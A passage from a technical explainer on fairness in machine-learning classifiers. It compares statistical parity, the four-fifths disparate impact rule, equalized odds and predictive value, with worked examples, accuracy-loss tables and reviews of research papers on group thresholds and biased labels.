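reference group: 1/2 + λ/(2s1).

The developer raises λ from zero until the difference is within the tolerance. Each group's threshold moves by an amount inversely proportional to the group's share of the population. For example, if the protected group is 20% of the population and λ is 0.08, the threshold is 0.30 for the protected group and 0.55 for the reference group. Selecting a protected-group member with q = 0.30 lowers the expected number of correct decisions by 0.4, while rejecting a reference-group member with q = 0.55 lowers it by only 0.1. But the protected group is a quarter the size of the reference group, so changing one decision in it changes its selection rate four times as much.

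For the ratio, the constraint is p0 − t p1 ≥ 0. Raising p0 by one point counts in full, but lowering p1 by one point counts for only t points, so rejecting reference-group members is less worthwhile. The protected group's threshold keeps the same formula, and the reference group's becomes

1/2 + tλ/(2s1).

Under the four-fifths rule, the reference group's shift is multiplied by 0.8. The λ that just meets the limit will usually differ between the parity difference and the disparate impact ratio, but for any given λ, the ratio rule relies more than the difference rule on selecting extra people from the protected group.

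The same factor appears in an algorithm that Lipton and colleagues used in their experiments. The algorithm starts from the unconstrained decisions and reverses those that reduce t p1 − p0 most per unit of accuracy lost. The factor also agrees with Menon and Williamson's rule. With groups of equal size and a limit of 0.8, their constant c̄ is 5/9, so the protected group's threshold falls by 5/9 of the fairness weight and the reference group's rises by 4/9, or 0.8 times as much.

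Both results are special cases of a theorem in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban, 2024). The theorem covers any measure that is a weighted sum of the model's decisions, and puts each person's threshold at 1/2 plus λ/2 times their weight. For the difference, the weights are 1/s1 in the reference group and −1/s0 in the protected group. For the linear form of the ratio rule, the reference group's weight is t/s1. The paper's corollary for the difference omits the 2 in the denominator, which would move the thresholds twice as far as necessary. The theorem is correct, as is the formula in an earlier version, *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (2022).

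Zeng and colleagues also prove that all such measures have the convex trade-off Menon and Williamson found for the difference. Each further cut of the same size in the difference therefore lowers accuracy at least as much as the last. Suppose the groups are the same size, and in each group 1% of people fall in each percentage point of q around 1/2. Closing a gap of 0.2 in selection rates moves the thresholds to 0.4 and 0.6. This reverses 10% of decisions and lowers their chance of being correct by 0.1 on average, so accuracy falls by one percentage point. Closing only half the gap lowers accuracy by a quarter of a point, because the people whose decisions change are nearly as likely to have one label as the other.

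### An example with base rates of 50% and 30%

Parity reduces accuracy much more when the features predict the labels perfectly, because every changed decision is then an error. Suppose the two groups are the same size, with base rates of 0.5 in the reference group and 0.3 in the protected group. An unconstrained model selects exactly the people with positive labels, so its accuracy is 100%. Its statistical parity difference is 0.2 in absolute value, and its disparate impact ratio is 0.6.

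A group's error rate is at least the difference between its selection rate and its base rate. If the two groups are the same size, each percentage point between either group's selection rate and its base rate lowers the highest possible overall accuracy by half a point.

| Limit | p1 | p0 | Ratio | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Difference of 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 5 |
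| Difference of 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 5 |
| Ratio of 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 5 |
| Ratio of 0.8 | 0.375 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 6.25 |
| Exact parity | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 10 |
| Exact parity | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1 | 10 |

Exact parity lowers accuracy by 10 points at any common rate between 0.3 and 0.5, because raising the rate within that range adds as many errors in the protected group as it removes in the reference group. The loss is larger outside that range. At 0.2, for example, the model rejects people with positive labels in both groups, and accuracy falls by 20 points.

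Holding the difference to 0.1 likewise lowers accuracy by 5 points wherever the selection rates lie between the two base rates. A developer who trains on the difference therefore can't use accuracy to choose between rates of 50% and 40%, which meet the four-fifths rule, and rates of 40% and 30%, which don't. Which pair the model reaches may depend on details of the training procedure.

The ratio rule favours raising p0 over lowering p1. The model starts 0.1 short of the limit, since 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.1. Raising p0 by 10 points makes up the shortfall, but lowering p1 alone would take 12.5 points. The thresholds show the same preference. When λ reaches 0.5, the protected group's threshold falls to 0, and the model can begin selecting people with negative labels. The reference group's threshold is then 0.9, so the model still selects everyone there with a positive label. Under a limit on the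 difference, that threshold would be 1, and the model could equally well start rejecting people in the reference group.

Group sizes can outweigh this preference. If the protected group is only 20% of the population, exact parity loses 4 points of accuracy when the model raises p0 to 0.5 and 16 points when it lowers p1 to 0.3. If the protected group is 80%, the losses are reversed. In this example, a limit on the difference favours changing decisions in the smaller group, while the four-fifths rule favours selecting more of the protected group until that group exceeds 5/9 of the population. With a protected group of 52%, a limit on the difference would lead to levelling down, but the four-fifths rule would not.

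### A lower bound on the errors

No training method can avoid the 10-point loss in accuracy in the example. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that under exact parity, the two groups' error rates add up to at least the gap between their base rates. Each group's error rate is at least the distance between its selection rate and its base rate. Because the two selection rates are equal, these distances add up to at least that gap. At least one group therefore has an error rate of at least half the gap.

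The same argument works for models that fall short of parity. If B is the gap in base rates and the reference group has both the higher base rate and the higher selection rate, then

error rate of protected group + error rate of reference group ≥ B − |D|.

In the example, a difference of 0.1 leaves a minimum of 0.1 for the sum, or an average of 5% across two equal groups. |D| also equals the larger selection rate, p1, times one minus the ratio, so a ratio limit of 0.8 gives a minimum of B − 0.2p1. This is 0.1 when p1 is 0.5 and 0.125 when p1 is 0.375, as in the table. Unlike the minimum for a fixed difference, this minimum depends on the selection rates.

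Zhao and Gordon's bound applies to the sum of the two groups' error rates, not to the increase in error caused by parity. If an unconstrained model has an error rate of 0.15 in each group, the sum is already 0.3, so a base-rate gap of 0.2 doesn't imply that parity would add any errors. The bound also weights both groups equally, while overall accuracy gives more weight to the larger group. This is why parity could reduce accuracy by only 4 points when the protected group is 20% of the population. Del Barrio and colleagues wrote in 2020 that nobody had found a general lower bound on the accuracy lost to exact parity in classification.

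### Hiding group membership from the model

Where the law rules out separate thresholds for each group, as in US hiring, developers can still use group membership during training. Lipton and colleagues call methods that use group membership only during training "disparate learning processes". They prove that such a method is never more accurate than group thresholds with the same selection rates.

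How much worse a model does without being given the group depends on how well the other features reveal it. If they reveal it completely, a flexible enough model can reproduce the group thresholds. Lipton and colleagues argue that such a model should be no less legally suspect than one that uses the group directly. If the features reveal the group only partly, the model treats members of the same group differently based on features unrelated to their qualifications.

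They illustrated this with 2,000 simulated job applicants. Past hiring depended only on work experience, which averaged 11 years for the men and 5 for the women. The women also tended to have longer hair. A model trained with Zafar and colleagues' covariance limit hired men and women at nearly equal rates, but it did so by favouring long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience whom the unconstrained model would have hired, and it hired some less experienced men with long hair.

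Like the covariance method, Menon and Williamson's rule for the most accurate classifier reorders people, because it raises a person's threshold as their estimated probability of belonging to the reference group rises. Suppose the ordinary threshold is 0.5, the fairness weight is 0.2 and c̄ is 0.5. A woman whose features give her a 20% chance of being a man faces a threshold of 0.44, while a woman with an 80% chance faces 0.56. The rule would select the first with a q of 0.45 and reject the second with a q of 0.55. Any method that comes close to the best accuracy without seeing group membership will reorder people in this way.

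Lipton and colleagues also used records of about 9,000 applicants to a computer science master's programme. Men and women had nearly equal admission rates, so they created a bias by relabelling 25% of the admitted women as rejected. An unconstrained model then had a ratio of 0.714. The covariance limit could raise it only to 0.776, while group thresholds reached 0.783 at the same accuracy. Group thresholds reached almost exact parity with a further accuracy loss of less than one percentage point. The covariance limit changed 43 people from admitted to rejected, including five women.

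The researchers also compared the two approaches on five public data sets. The table shows the ratio each approach achieved at the accuracy of the model with the covariance limit.

| Data set and protected group | Accuracy without a limit | Accuracy compared | Ratio, covariance limit | Ratio, group thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income, women | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Bank marketing, married | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
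| Credit default, women | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Employee attrition, married | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Customer attrition, married | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

Group thresholds have a large apparent advantage partly because the covariance method performed poorly. Zafar and colleagues reached parity on their own version of the Adult data, so the ratio of 0.29 may be due to a difference in set-up. On the credit data, the covariance limit lowered both accuracy and the ratio, so group thresholds could lose 8 points of accuracy and still match it. A positive prediction in that data means default, so the ratio compares adverse outcomes rather than favourable ones.

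### Measured trade-offs in 2026

Wilms and Heitz (2026) showed in *Fairness vs Performance* that group thresholds are also optimal for a wide range of fairness measures and for partial fairness. They studied the Pareto frontier, the set of decision rules that can't be improved on accuracy or fairness without getting worse on the other. When fairness means a small difference in selection rates, every rule on the frontier selects the people above a threshold in each group. For some measures that depend on how a decision affects people, the best rule can instead select the people below a threshold in one group.

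They tested this on the Adult data with men and women as the groups. They trained a logistic regression on 5,000 people without using sex as an input, then tried 100 thresholds for each group, or 10,000 combinations, on the other 40,222 people. They compared the results with those of a method by Suyun Liu and Luis Nunes Vicente, which trains for accuracy and a small parity difference at once and doesn't use sex in its decisions. Separate thresholds for men and women gave better accuracy at every level of fairness.

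Knowing people's sex explains only part of this advantage. Group thresholds were also more accurate when accuracy was the only goal, where the best threshold is 0.5 for both groups and so knowing sex makes no difference. Wilms and Heitz attribute that part of the gap to the failure of Liu and Vicente's method to reproduce a sharp threshold. At a statistical parity difference of 0.05, Liu and Vicente's method had in effect lowered the threshold for one sex and raised it for the other, without access to anyone's sex. The comparison slightly favours group thresholds, because Wilms and Heitz chose the best threshold combinations on the same people they used to measure accuracy.

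One proposed use of the frontier is to check whether a less discriminatory alternative exists, which matters in disparate-impact cases. Computing the frontier requires only the distribution of q in each group. But the frontier includes rules that US employers cannot legally use, so a model that falls short of it may still be the best lawful option.

A developer may also want to change the tolerance after training, for example if a regulator tightens its guidance. Group thresholds make this easy. FairBayes, a method Zeng and colleagues based on their theorem, estimates q once and then searches for the λ that meets each new tolerance. Penalties and hard constraints usually require retraining.

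In *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, Sakata and Fukuchi (2026) tried to improve the models to which such thresholds are applied. When a developer relaxes the tolerance, each group's threshold moves from its parity value back towards 1/2, which changes the decision for the people it passes. Accuracy rises by the sum of |2q − 1| over those people, divided by the population size. More of this gain comes from the first small relaxations if those people are concentrated near the parity threshold. Sakata and Fukuchi's method, Guidance to Fairest-Boundary (GFB), trains a neural network to represent people in a way that encourages this concentration while still predicting the labels.

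The table compares GFB with FairBayes and three other methods on two sets of face photographs and two sets of tabular data. EPO and FairBiNN train a separate model for each trade-off, while YOTO trains one model that takes the desired trade-off as an input. Each figure is a hypervolume, the area that a method's results cover when accuracy and the absolute difference are rescaled to a common range. A larger area is better. The figures are averages over five runs with ten trade-offs each.

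| Data set, label and groups | GFB | FairBayes | YOTO | EPO | FairBiNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, "attractive", gender | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| UTKFace, aged 30 or over, gender | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Adult, high income, gender | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| COMPAS, reoffending, race | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.84 |

GFB scored higher than FairBayes on all four data sets, but on Adult the gap of 0.016 was smaller than the standard deviation between runs, which was about 0.04. The result on CelebA is much clearer. GFB's higher scores are consistent with the theorem, which assumes that the model has each person's true q. A new representation can't add information to the features, so GFB's advantage probably comes from better estimates of q where those estimates affect the trade-off. FairBiNN had the best hypervolume on UTKFace and COMPAS,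 but at some settings it produced poor results that this measure doesn't penalize. On a second measure that does penalize them, GFB did best on every data set.

Adjusting thresholds is faster than training a new model for each trade-off. On CelebA, EPO took about 76 minutes to train for each trade-off. GFB trained once in about 50 minutes and FairBayes once in about 30, and either could then adjust its thresholds in about 0.05 seconds. Hypervolume is less useful for a developer with a fixed limit on the parity difference, because the rescaling hides how many points of accuracy the model loses at that limit.

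### When the recorded labels are biased

Accuracy in the CelebA results means agreement with the data set's labels about who is attractive. Similarly, a hiring model trained on past managers' decisions is accurate if it agrees with the managers. If the managers underrated the protected group, narrowing the gap in selection rates could lower accuracy on the recorded labels while raising it on the true ones.

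Michael Wick, Swetasudha Panda and Jean-Baptiste Tristan made this argument with experiments in *Unlocking Fairness* (2019). They added known amounts of bias to data and found that the conflict between fairness and accuracy could disappear when they evaluated models on the unbiased labels. *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (2022) uses a similar approach, discarding some of a minority group's positive examples from data whose original labels are known.

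In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) worked out when a fairness constraint recovers the classifier that is most accurate on the true labels. They focused on equal opportunity, which requires equal true positive rates. One of their models of bias randomly mislabels some qualified members of the protected group as unqualified, and another randomly leaves some of them out of the training data. They proved that training with equal opportunity recovers the best classifier under either kind of bias, or both together, if certain conditions hold.

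Blum and Stangl conclude that statistical parity fails under both kinds of bias, but they appear to be mistaken about mislabelling. Changing labels removes nobody from the data, and their set-up assumes that the best classifier selects the same share of each group, so that classifier satisfies parity exactly. Among classifiers that satisfy parity, it is also the most accurate on the recorded labels, under the same conditions as their result for equal opportunity.

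For example, suppose two groups are the same size, half of each group is truly qualified, and the features identify exactly who is qualified. Managers randomly record 60% of the qualified members of the protected group as unqualified. A qualified member of that group then has a 40% chance of a positive recorded label, so an unconstrained model rejects the whole group.

| Limit | p1 | p0 | Accuracy on recorded labels | Accuracy on true labels |
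|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0 | 90% | 75% |
| Difference of 0.1, or ratio of 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 86% | 95% |
| Exact parity | 0.50 | 0.50 | 85% | 100% |

Parity raises accuracy by 25 points, but a developer who looked only at the recorded labels would conclude that it lowers accuracy by 5. Limiting either the statistical parity difference or the disparate impact ratio produces most of the 25-point gain.

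Parity fails when people are missing from the data and the developer measures selection rates on that data. Suppose the protected group has 100 qualified and 100 unqualified applicants, but half of the qualified ones are missing from the records. The best classifier selects 50 of the remaining 150, or a third, compared with half of the reference group. Enforcing parity on these records would make the model select unqualified people. But selection rates can be measured without labels, so an employer that still has the full list of applicants can use that list. The best classifier satisfies parity there.

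The argument also holds only if the managers' mistakes are random among qualified people. If the mistakes follow a pattern that the model can learn, the model can't distinguish wrongly rejected people from unqualified ones. In the earlier example, the recorded base rates are 50% and 30%. If the true rate is 50% in both groups, a model that matches the records perfectly is 90% accurate on the true labels. To reach parity at 50%, it must select another 20% of the protected group from the 70% with negative records, all of whom have the same score. If it picks at random, fewer than a third of those it adds are qualified, and accuracy on the true labels falls to about 86%. The developer still needs a score that ranks people correctly, because parity only corrects the number selected.

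Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019) make a broader claim in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* They prove that for any fair classifier with less than the best accuracy on the given data, there are ideal distributions of the data on which it is both fair and as accurate as possible. They prove this for equal opportunity and say the arguments extend to statistical parity. The proof doesn't show that any of these distributions describes the real population. They also assume that the recorded labels are true and place the bias in the features, which may separate qualified from unqualified people less clearly in the disadvantaged group. As a more practical step, they suggest collecting additional features that improve this separation, which can reduce the trade-off without assuming that the labels are biased.

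Parity makes a perfectly accurate model less accurate unless the true base rates are equal, since Zhao and Gordon's bound applies to true labels as well as recorded ones. Blum and Stangl assume equal rates, pointing to alleged crimes that different groups commit at similar rates but that lead to very different arrest rates. They acknowledge that this assumption may not be realistic everywhere. If the true base rates were 50% and 40%, a perfectly accurate model would just meet the four-fifths rule, and exact parity would add 5 percentage points of error against the true labels if the groups were the same size.

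## Conflicts with equal error rates and predictive value

Equal error rates and equal predictive value, two of the main alternatives to statistical parity, both compare a model's decisions with people's labels. If base rates differ, no useful model can fully satisfy either criterion and also select both groups at the same rate. Even a perfectly accurate model, which has an error rate of zero in every group, would select the groups at different rates and so violate statistical parity.

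### From equal error rates to unequal selection rates

The table shows a model's decisions about 1,000 people from each group. The base rates are again 50% in the reference group and 30% in the protected group, but this model makes mistakes.

| | Reference, positive label | Reference, negative label | Protected, positive label | Protected, negative label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 400 | 100 | 240 | 140 |
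| Rejected | 100 | 400 | 60 | 560 |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of people with positive labels whom the model selects. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people with negative labels whom it selects. Here the TPR is 0.8 and the FPR is 0.2 in both groups, so the model satisfies equalized odds. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed this condition and a weaker one, equal opportunity, which requires only equal true positive rates. A lender that satisfies equal opportunity approves the same share of applicants who would repay in each group, but may approve different shares of those who would default.

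Predictive value is the share of selected people who have positive labels, calculated by row from the same table. It is 400/500, or 0.80, in the reference group and 240/380, or 0.63, in the protected group.

The model selects 50% of the reference group and 38% of the protected group, which gives a statistical parity difference of −0.12 and a disparate impact ratio of 0.76. The ratio is below 0.8, so the model fails the four-fifths rule even though its error rates are equal across the two groups.

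To see why, write b0 and b1 for the base rates of the protected and reference groups. Everyone the model selects is either a true positive or a false positive, so

p0 = b0 TPR + (1 − b0) FPR = FPR + b0(TPR − FPR),

and p1 has the same form with b1. Subtracting one from the other removes the first FPR and leaves

|D| = |TPR − FPR| × |b1 − b0|.

In the example, the difference is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. It is zero only if the base rates match or the TPR equals the FPR. A model with equal TPR and FPR selects people with negative labels at the same rate as people with positive ones, so its decisions are independent of the labels.

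Under equalized odds, the disparate impact ratio depends only on the base rates and on FPR/TPR. With base rates of 0.5 and 0.3, it reaches 0.8 only if the FPR is at least a third of the TPR. In the example, the FPR is a quarter of the TPR, so the disparate impact ratio is below 0.8.

The two measures therefore change differently when a developer adds a lottery to the model. Rejecting a random half of the people the model selects gives selection rates of 25% and 19%, which halves the difference to 0.06 but leaves the ratio at 0.76. Selecting a random half of the people the model rejects gives rates of 75% and 69%. The difference is again 0.06, but the ratio rises to 0.92, and equalized odds holds in both cases.

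Combining equalized odds with a limit on either the statistical parity difference or the disparate impact ratio greatly reduces accuracy, even when the features predict the labels perfectly. Suppose two groups are the same size, and 50% of one and 30% of the other have positive labels. If the difference can be at most 0.1, the most accurate model selects half of the people with positive labels and no one else. Its selection rates are 25% and 15%, and its accuracy is 80%. Under the four-fifths rule, the most accurate model selects everyone with a positive label and a third of everyone else. Its selection rates are 67% and 53%, and its accuracy is also 80%. Without equalized odds, either limit would lower accuracy by only 5 points.

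Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove a general bound for the difference. Under equalized odds, the error rate is at least

min(b, 1 − b) × (1 − |D|/|b1 − b0|),

where b is the base rate of the whole population. With b = 0.4 and a difference of 0.1, this gives the same 20% error.

### From equal selection rates to unequal error rates

Conversely, enforcing parity can make error rates unequal. Suppose the labels are perfectly predictable and the model must select 40% of each group. In the reference group, it selects 400 of the 500 people with positive labels. In the protected group, it selects all 300 people with positive labels and another 100 with negative labels. The table includes two other common selection rates.

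| Selection rate in both groups | TPR, reference and protected | FPR, reference and protected | Predictive value, reference and protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.60 and 1.00 | 0 and 0 | 1.00 and 1.00 |
| 40% | 0.80 and 1.00 | 0 and 0.14 | 1.00 and 0.75 |
| 50% | 1.00 and 1.00 | 0 and 0.29 | 1.00 and 0.60 |

When the model selects 40% of each group, it rejects a fifth of the qualified people in the reference group and none of the qualified people in the protected group. A quarter of the people it selects from the protected group are unqualified.

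Parity can coexist with weaker versions of equal error rates and equal predictive value. At a 50% selection rate the model satisfies equal opportunity, and at 30% it has equal predictive value. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) explains more generally that requiring only one half of equalized odds removes the conflict with parity, as does comparing predictive value only among selected people. A developer could therefore choose a selection rate that lets them report parity alongside a second fairness criterion. Their report would omit, for instance, that at 30% the model rejects 200 qualified people from the reference group and none from the protected group.

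### Equal predictive value

The full version of equal predictive value, which textbooks call sufficiency, also covers rejected people. Besides the same predictive value (PPV), it requires the same false omission rate (FOR), which is the share of rejected people who have positive labels. Everyone with a positive label is either selected or rejected, so

b0 = p0 PPV + (1 − p0) FOR = FOR + p0(PPV − FOR).

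Subtracting this from the same equation for the reference group and rearranging gives

|D| = |b1 − b0| / |PPV − FOR|.

When both groups have the same PPV and FOR, the statistical parity difference is at least as large as the gap in base rates, because PPV − FOR can't exceed one. Under equalized odds, it is at most that large. For example, if the base rates are 50% and 30%, a PPV of 0.8 and a FOR of 0.2 in both groups imply selection rates of 50% and 17%. The disparate impact ratio is then 0.33, much worse than the 0.76 under equalized odds.

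Statistical parity conflicts with equal predictive value even when a model selects people at random, because each group's predictive value then equals its base rate, and the base rates differ. *Machine learning fairness notions* lists decisions unrelated to the labels as an exception, which appears to be a mistake. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that no score can satisfy both parity and sufficiency when base rates are unequal.

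Equalized odds and equal predictive value also conflict with each other. The odds that a selected person has a positive label are

PPV/(1 − PPV) = b/(1 − b) × TPR/FPR,

where b is the base rate of the person's group. If the TPR and FPR are the same in both groups, the predictive values differ whenever the base rates do, unless the model has no false positives or no true positives.

This conflict was behind a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to score defendants' risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were almost twice as likely as white people to have received a higher-risk score. The company that made COMPAS answered that its scores predicted reoffending equally well in both groups. Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group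 Assessment*, explain that both claims can be true when base rates differ.

### How tolerances soften the conflicts

Few developers need exact equality. For approximate parity and approximate equalized odds, Matsui Smola and Smola prove that

|b1 − b0| × |TPR − FPR| ≤ |D| + E,

where E is the larger of the two gaps between the groups, in TPR and in FPR. The bound holds with either group's TPR and FPR on the left. In the example, the left-hand side is 0.12, and the developer can divide that amount between the two criteria. A model with a TPR of 0.77 and an FPR of 0.17 in the reference group, and 0.83 and 0.23 in the protected group, has a difference of 0.06 and a ratio of 0.87.

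Meeting the four-fifths rule requires an even smaller departure from equalized odds. If a slightly lower threshold raised the protected group's TPR to 0.82 and its FPR to 0.22, the model would select 40% of that group and the ratio would be exactly 0.8. An audit could easily miss an error-rate gap of two percentage points. The conflict is greater for a more accurate model. A perfect model has a ratio of 0.6, and raising it to 0.8 by selecting more of the protected group would require an FPR of 0.14 in that group.

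Real data sets can have smaller gaps in base rates than this example. Matsui Smola and Smola report gaps of 0.199 between men and women in the Adult income data, 0.132 between Black and white defendants in COMPAS, and 0.086 between white and non-white people in Californian census data. For a model with a TPR 0.6 above its FPR, the two departures must add up to at least 0.12, 0.08 and 0.05 respectively. Most of the methods they tested for learning fair features did noticeably worse than this bound. Randomised thresholds chosen separately for each group came close to it at low levels of unfairness.

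A similar calculation for predictive value gives

|b1 − b0| ≤ |D| + V,

where V is the larger of the gaps in PPV and FOR. With base rates of 0.5 and 0.3, a difference of 0.1 leaves a gap of at least 0.1 in one of the predictive measures. This bound has no factor for how informative the model is, so making the model less accurate doesn't relax it.

*Gradual (In)Compatibility of Fairness Criteria* (2021) measures the violations by mutual information, which is how much one variable reveals about another. Its formulas imply that at exact parity, sufficiency is violated more than equalized odds, and the difference is how much group membership reveals about the label. Training can't reduce this difference because it depends only on the data.

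Higher accuracy eases the conflict between equalized odds and sufficiency. *Beyond Impossibility* (2022) shows that a fairly accurate classifier can keep violations of both small. A developer who makes a model more accurate may therefore settle a dispute like the one over COMPAS while moving further from statistical parity.

### The January 2026 compatibility paper

Three researchers at the Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security revisited the conflict between parity and equalized odds in January 2026. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, assume two groups, yes-or-no labels and decisions, and labels free of past discrimination. They prove that a model with equalized odds satisfies parity only if

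(b0 − b1)(TPR − FPR) = 0.

This is the earlier formula with the difference set to zero. They describe it as similar to a 2020 result by Pratyush Garg and colleagues, and it does not change the standard account.

The paper's main addition is a way to graph the conflict. When TPR is plotted against FPR, the points that give a group the same selection rate form a straight line with slope −(1 − b)/b, where b is the group's base rate. Groups with different base rates therefore have lines with different slopes. If their selection rates are equal, the two lines cross only on the diagonal where TPR equals FPR, as in random selection.

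Their example is a bank that preselects mortgage applications. A third of 6,000 experienced workers repaid on time, compared with 10% of 2,000 young workers. A model with a TPR of 0.7 and an FPR of 0.3 in both groups selects 43% of the experienced workers and 34% of the young ones. The difference of 0.09 is within the common tolerance of 0.1, but the ratio of 0.78 fails the four-fifths rule. If the bank instead selects 30% of each group and keeps the TPR at 0.7, the FPR is 0.10 for experienced workers and 0.26 for young ones.

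To check a profiling system for discrimination, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights recommends comparing a group's share of the people selected with its share of the population. Bargh and colleagues show that this test is equivalent to parity, and they advise checking for unequal base rates before relying on it. The advice is sound, since a system can pass the test with very unequal error rates. Their conclusion that anyone who needs both parity and equalized odds must select at random is true only if both conditions must be met exactly. Even small tolerances allow a useful model.

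The result also assumes two classes. Grazioso and colleagues show that parity and equalized odds can both hold with three or more classes, under strict conditions. Suppose a lender's data labels borrowers as weak, good or excellent. Both groups have 40% weak borrowers, but one has more good borrowers and the other more excellent ones. A model that rejects the weak borrowers and treats everyone else alike satisfies both criteria, although its predictions are informative and the groups have different class proportions.

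### Choosing a criterion

In his 2016 blog post *approaching fairness*, Moritz Hardt argued that parity "cripples machine learning" and fails to guarantee fairness. One reason he gave with Price and Srebro is that parity allows a model to select qualified people from one group and unqualified people from another, an objection they credit to Dwork and colleagues. The other is that parity rules out a perfect predictor when base rates differ, while equalized odds always permits one.

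Hardt and colleagues estimated the cost using 301,536 credit scores from 2003, covering four racial groups. They assumed a lender profits from a loan if the borrower has at least an 82% chance of not defaulting. The table shows each rule's profit as a share of the maximum.

| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
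| Statistical parity | 69.8% |

With one threshold for everyone, Black people who would not have defaulted found it much harder to qualify than others did. Under statistical parity, they found it easier. Equalized odds costs the lender more than equal opportunity because the lender has to predict as poorly for every group as it does for the group whose defaults are hardest to predict.

These figures probably overstate the case against limits on selection rates. They apply to exact parity, and a lender that only had to meet the four-fifths rule would probably lose less, because the last steps towards parity tend to be the most expensive. Hardt and colleagues also labelled people by whether they defaulted on any account, which is far more common than defaulting on a new loan. They chose this label because it made the difference between their two criteria clearer.

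They acknowledge that labels can be unreliable or biased, and that no criterion of this kind can prove a model fair. In one of their examples, a score uses a proxy for group membership, such as the language a person speaks at home. In another, it uses wealth, which directly affects repayment. The labels, groups and scores have the same joint distribution in both cases, so parity, equalized odds and equal predictive value give the same results for both, although many people would consider only the use of language unfair.

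*Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (Yeom and Tschantz, 2018) argues that the choice of fairness criterion should depend on beliefs about the labels. The paper uses "construct" for the true quality that a recorded label stands in for. For example, if the label is rearrest, the construct is reoffending. It defines a model as amplifying disparity if the gap in its selection rates between groups is larger than the gap in the construct.

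Earlier work by Sorelle Friedler and colleagues describes two opposing beliefs. Under "We're All Equal", the groups don't differ in the construct, the underlying quality the labels are meant to measure. Any gap in selection rates then exceeds the true difference, which is called amplification, and parity is the right test. Under "What You See Is What You Get", the labels are accurate. Equalized odds then prevents amplification because it keeps the gap in selection rates no larger than the gap in base rates, and it still allows a perfectly accurate model.

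Equal predictive value does not prevent amplification under either belief. With base rates of 0.5 in the reference group and 0.3 in the protected group, a model can have a positive predictive value just above 0.5 and a false omission rate just below 0.3 in both groups. It then selects almost everyone in the reference group and almost nobody in the protected group.

Yeom and Tschantz think that neither belief is likely to hold exactly. They therefore propose a test for intermediate cases, where a fraction α of the recorded gap is real:

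|D| ≤ α × |b1 − b0|.

If half of a recorded gap of 0.2 is real, the tolerance is 0.1. Setting the tolerance this way is better justified than using 0.1 everywhere by convention. Like any limit on the difference, the tolerance doesn't guarantee a particular ratio.

The test's weakness is that α is usually impossible to measure. If α is too high, the model can amplify disparity, and if it is too low, the model loses accuracy.

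Parity is most attractive when the labels record past discrimination. In *Balancing Fairness, Privacy, and Accuracy*, Ekanayake, Naghizade and Chan (2026) train on the difference because it doesn't depend on labels that may contain historical bias. However, their model's accuracy term rewards agreement with those labels, so the bias can affect which members of each group the model selects. Their penalty also uses raw probabilities, and their average can be far from the actual selection rates.

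Biased labels are a bigger problem for equalized odds than for equal opportunity. In the earlier example, where managers recorded 60% of the protected group's qualified members as unqualified, a model that selects exactly the qualified people has a TPR of 1 in both groups on the recorded labels. But its recorded FPR is 0 in the reference group and 0.375 in the protected group, because the people the managers misjudged count as false positives. The correct model therefore satisfies equal opportunity but violates equalized odds.

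*Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models* (2019) goes further and argues that equalized odds is counterproductive in most scenarios of interest. But it finds clear uses for parity, as an assumption about the groups or as a deliberate intervention in favour of one. Matsui Smola and Smola suggest that equal selection rates may matter most in hiring and equal error rates in criminal justice. Grazioso and colleagues give medicine as a case where parity makes little sense, because a disease can be more common in one sex than the other.

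Grazioso and colleagues note that neither the General Data Protection Regulation nor the EU's AI Act specifies how to measure bias. From December 2027, the AI Act will require providers of many high-risk systems to examine their data for bias, but the choice of criterion will depend on the providers, standards bodies and ultimately how non-discrimination law is interpreted.

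## How equal rates can hide unequal treatment

A model with a statistical parity difference of zero may still select the wrong people within a group, or select too few or too many people overall. Its selection rates may also be unequal within subgroups or at another decision threshold. Using the disparate impact ratio instead doesn't help, because both measures treat equal selection rates as parity.

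### Selecting the wrong members of a group

Suppose 100 people from each group apply for jobs, and 20 in each group are qualified. An employer assesses the reference group carefully and picks 20 people, 16 of them qualified. It then picks 20 people from the protected group at random, and on average four are qualified. Both selection rates are 20%, but a qualified applicant's chance of selection is 80% in the reference group and 20% in the protected group.

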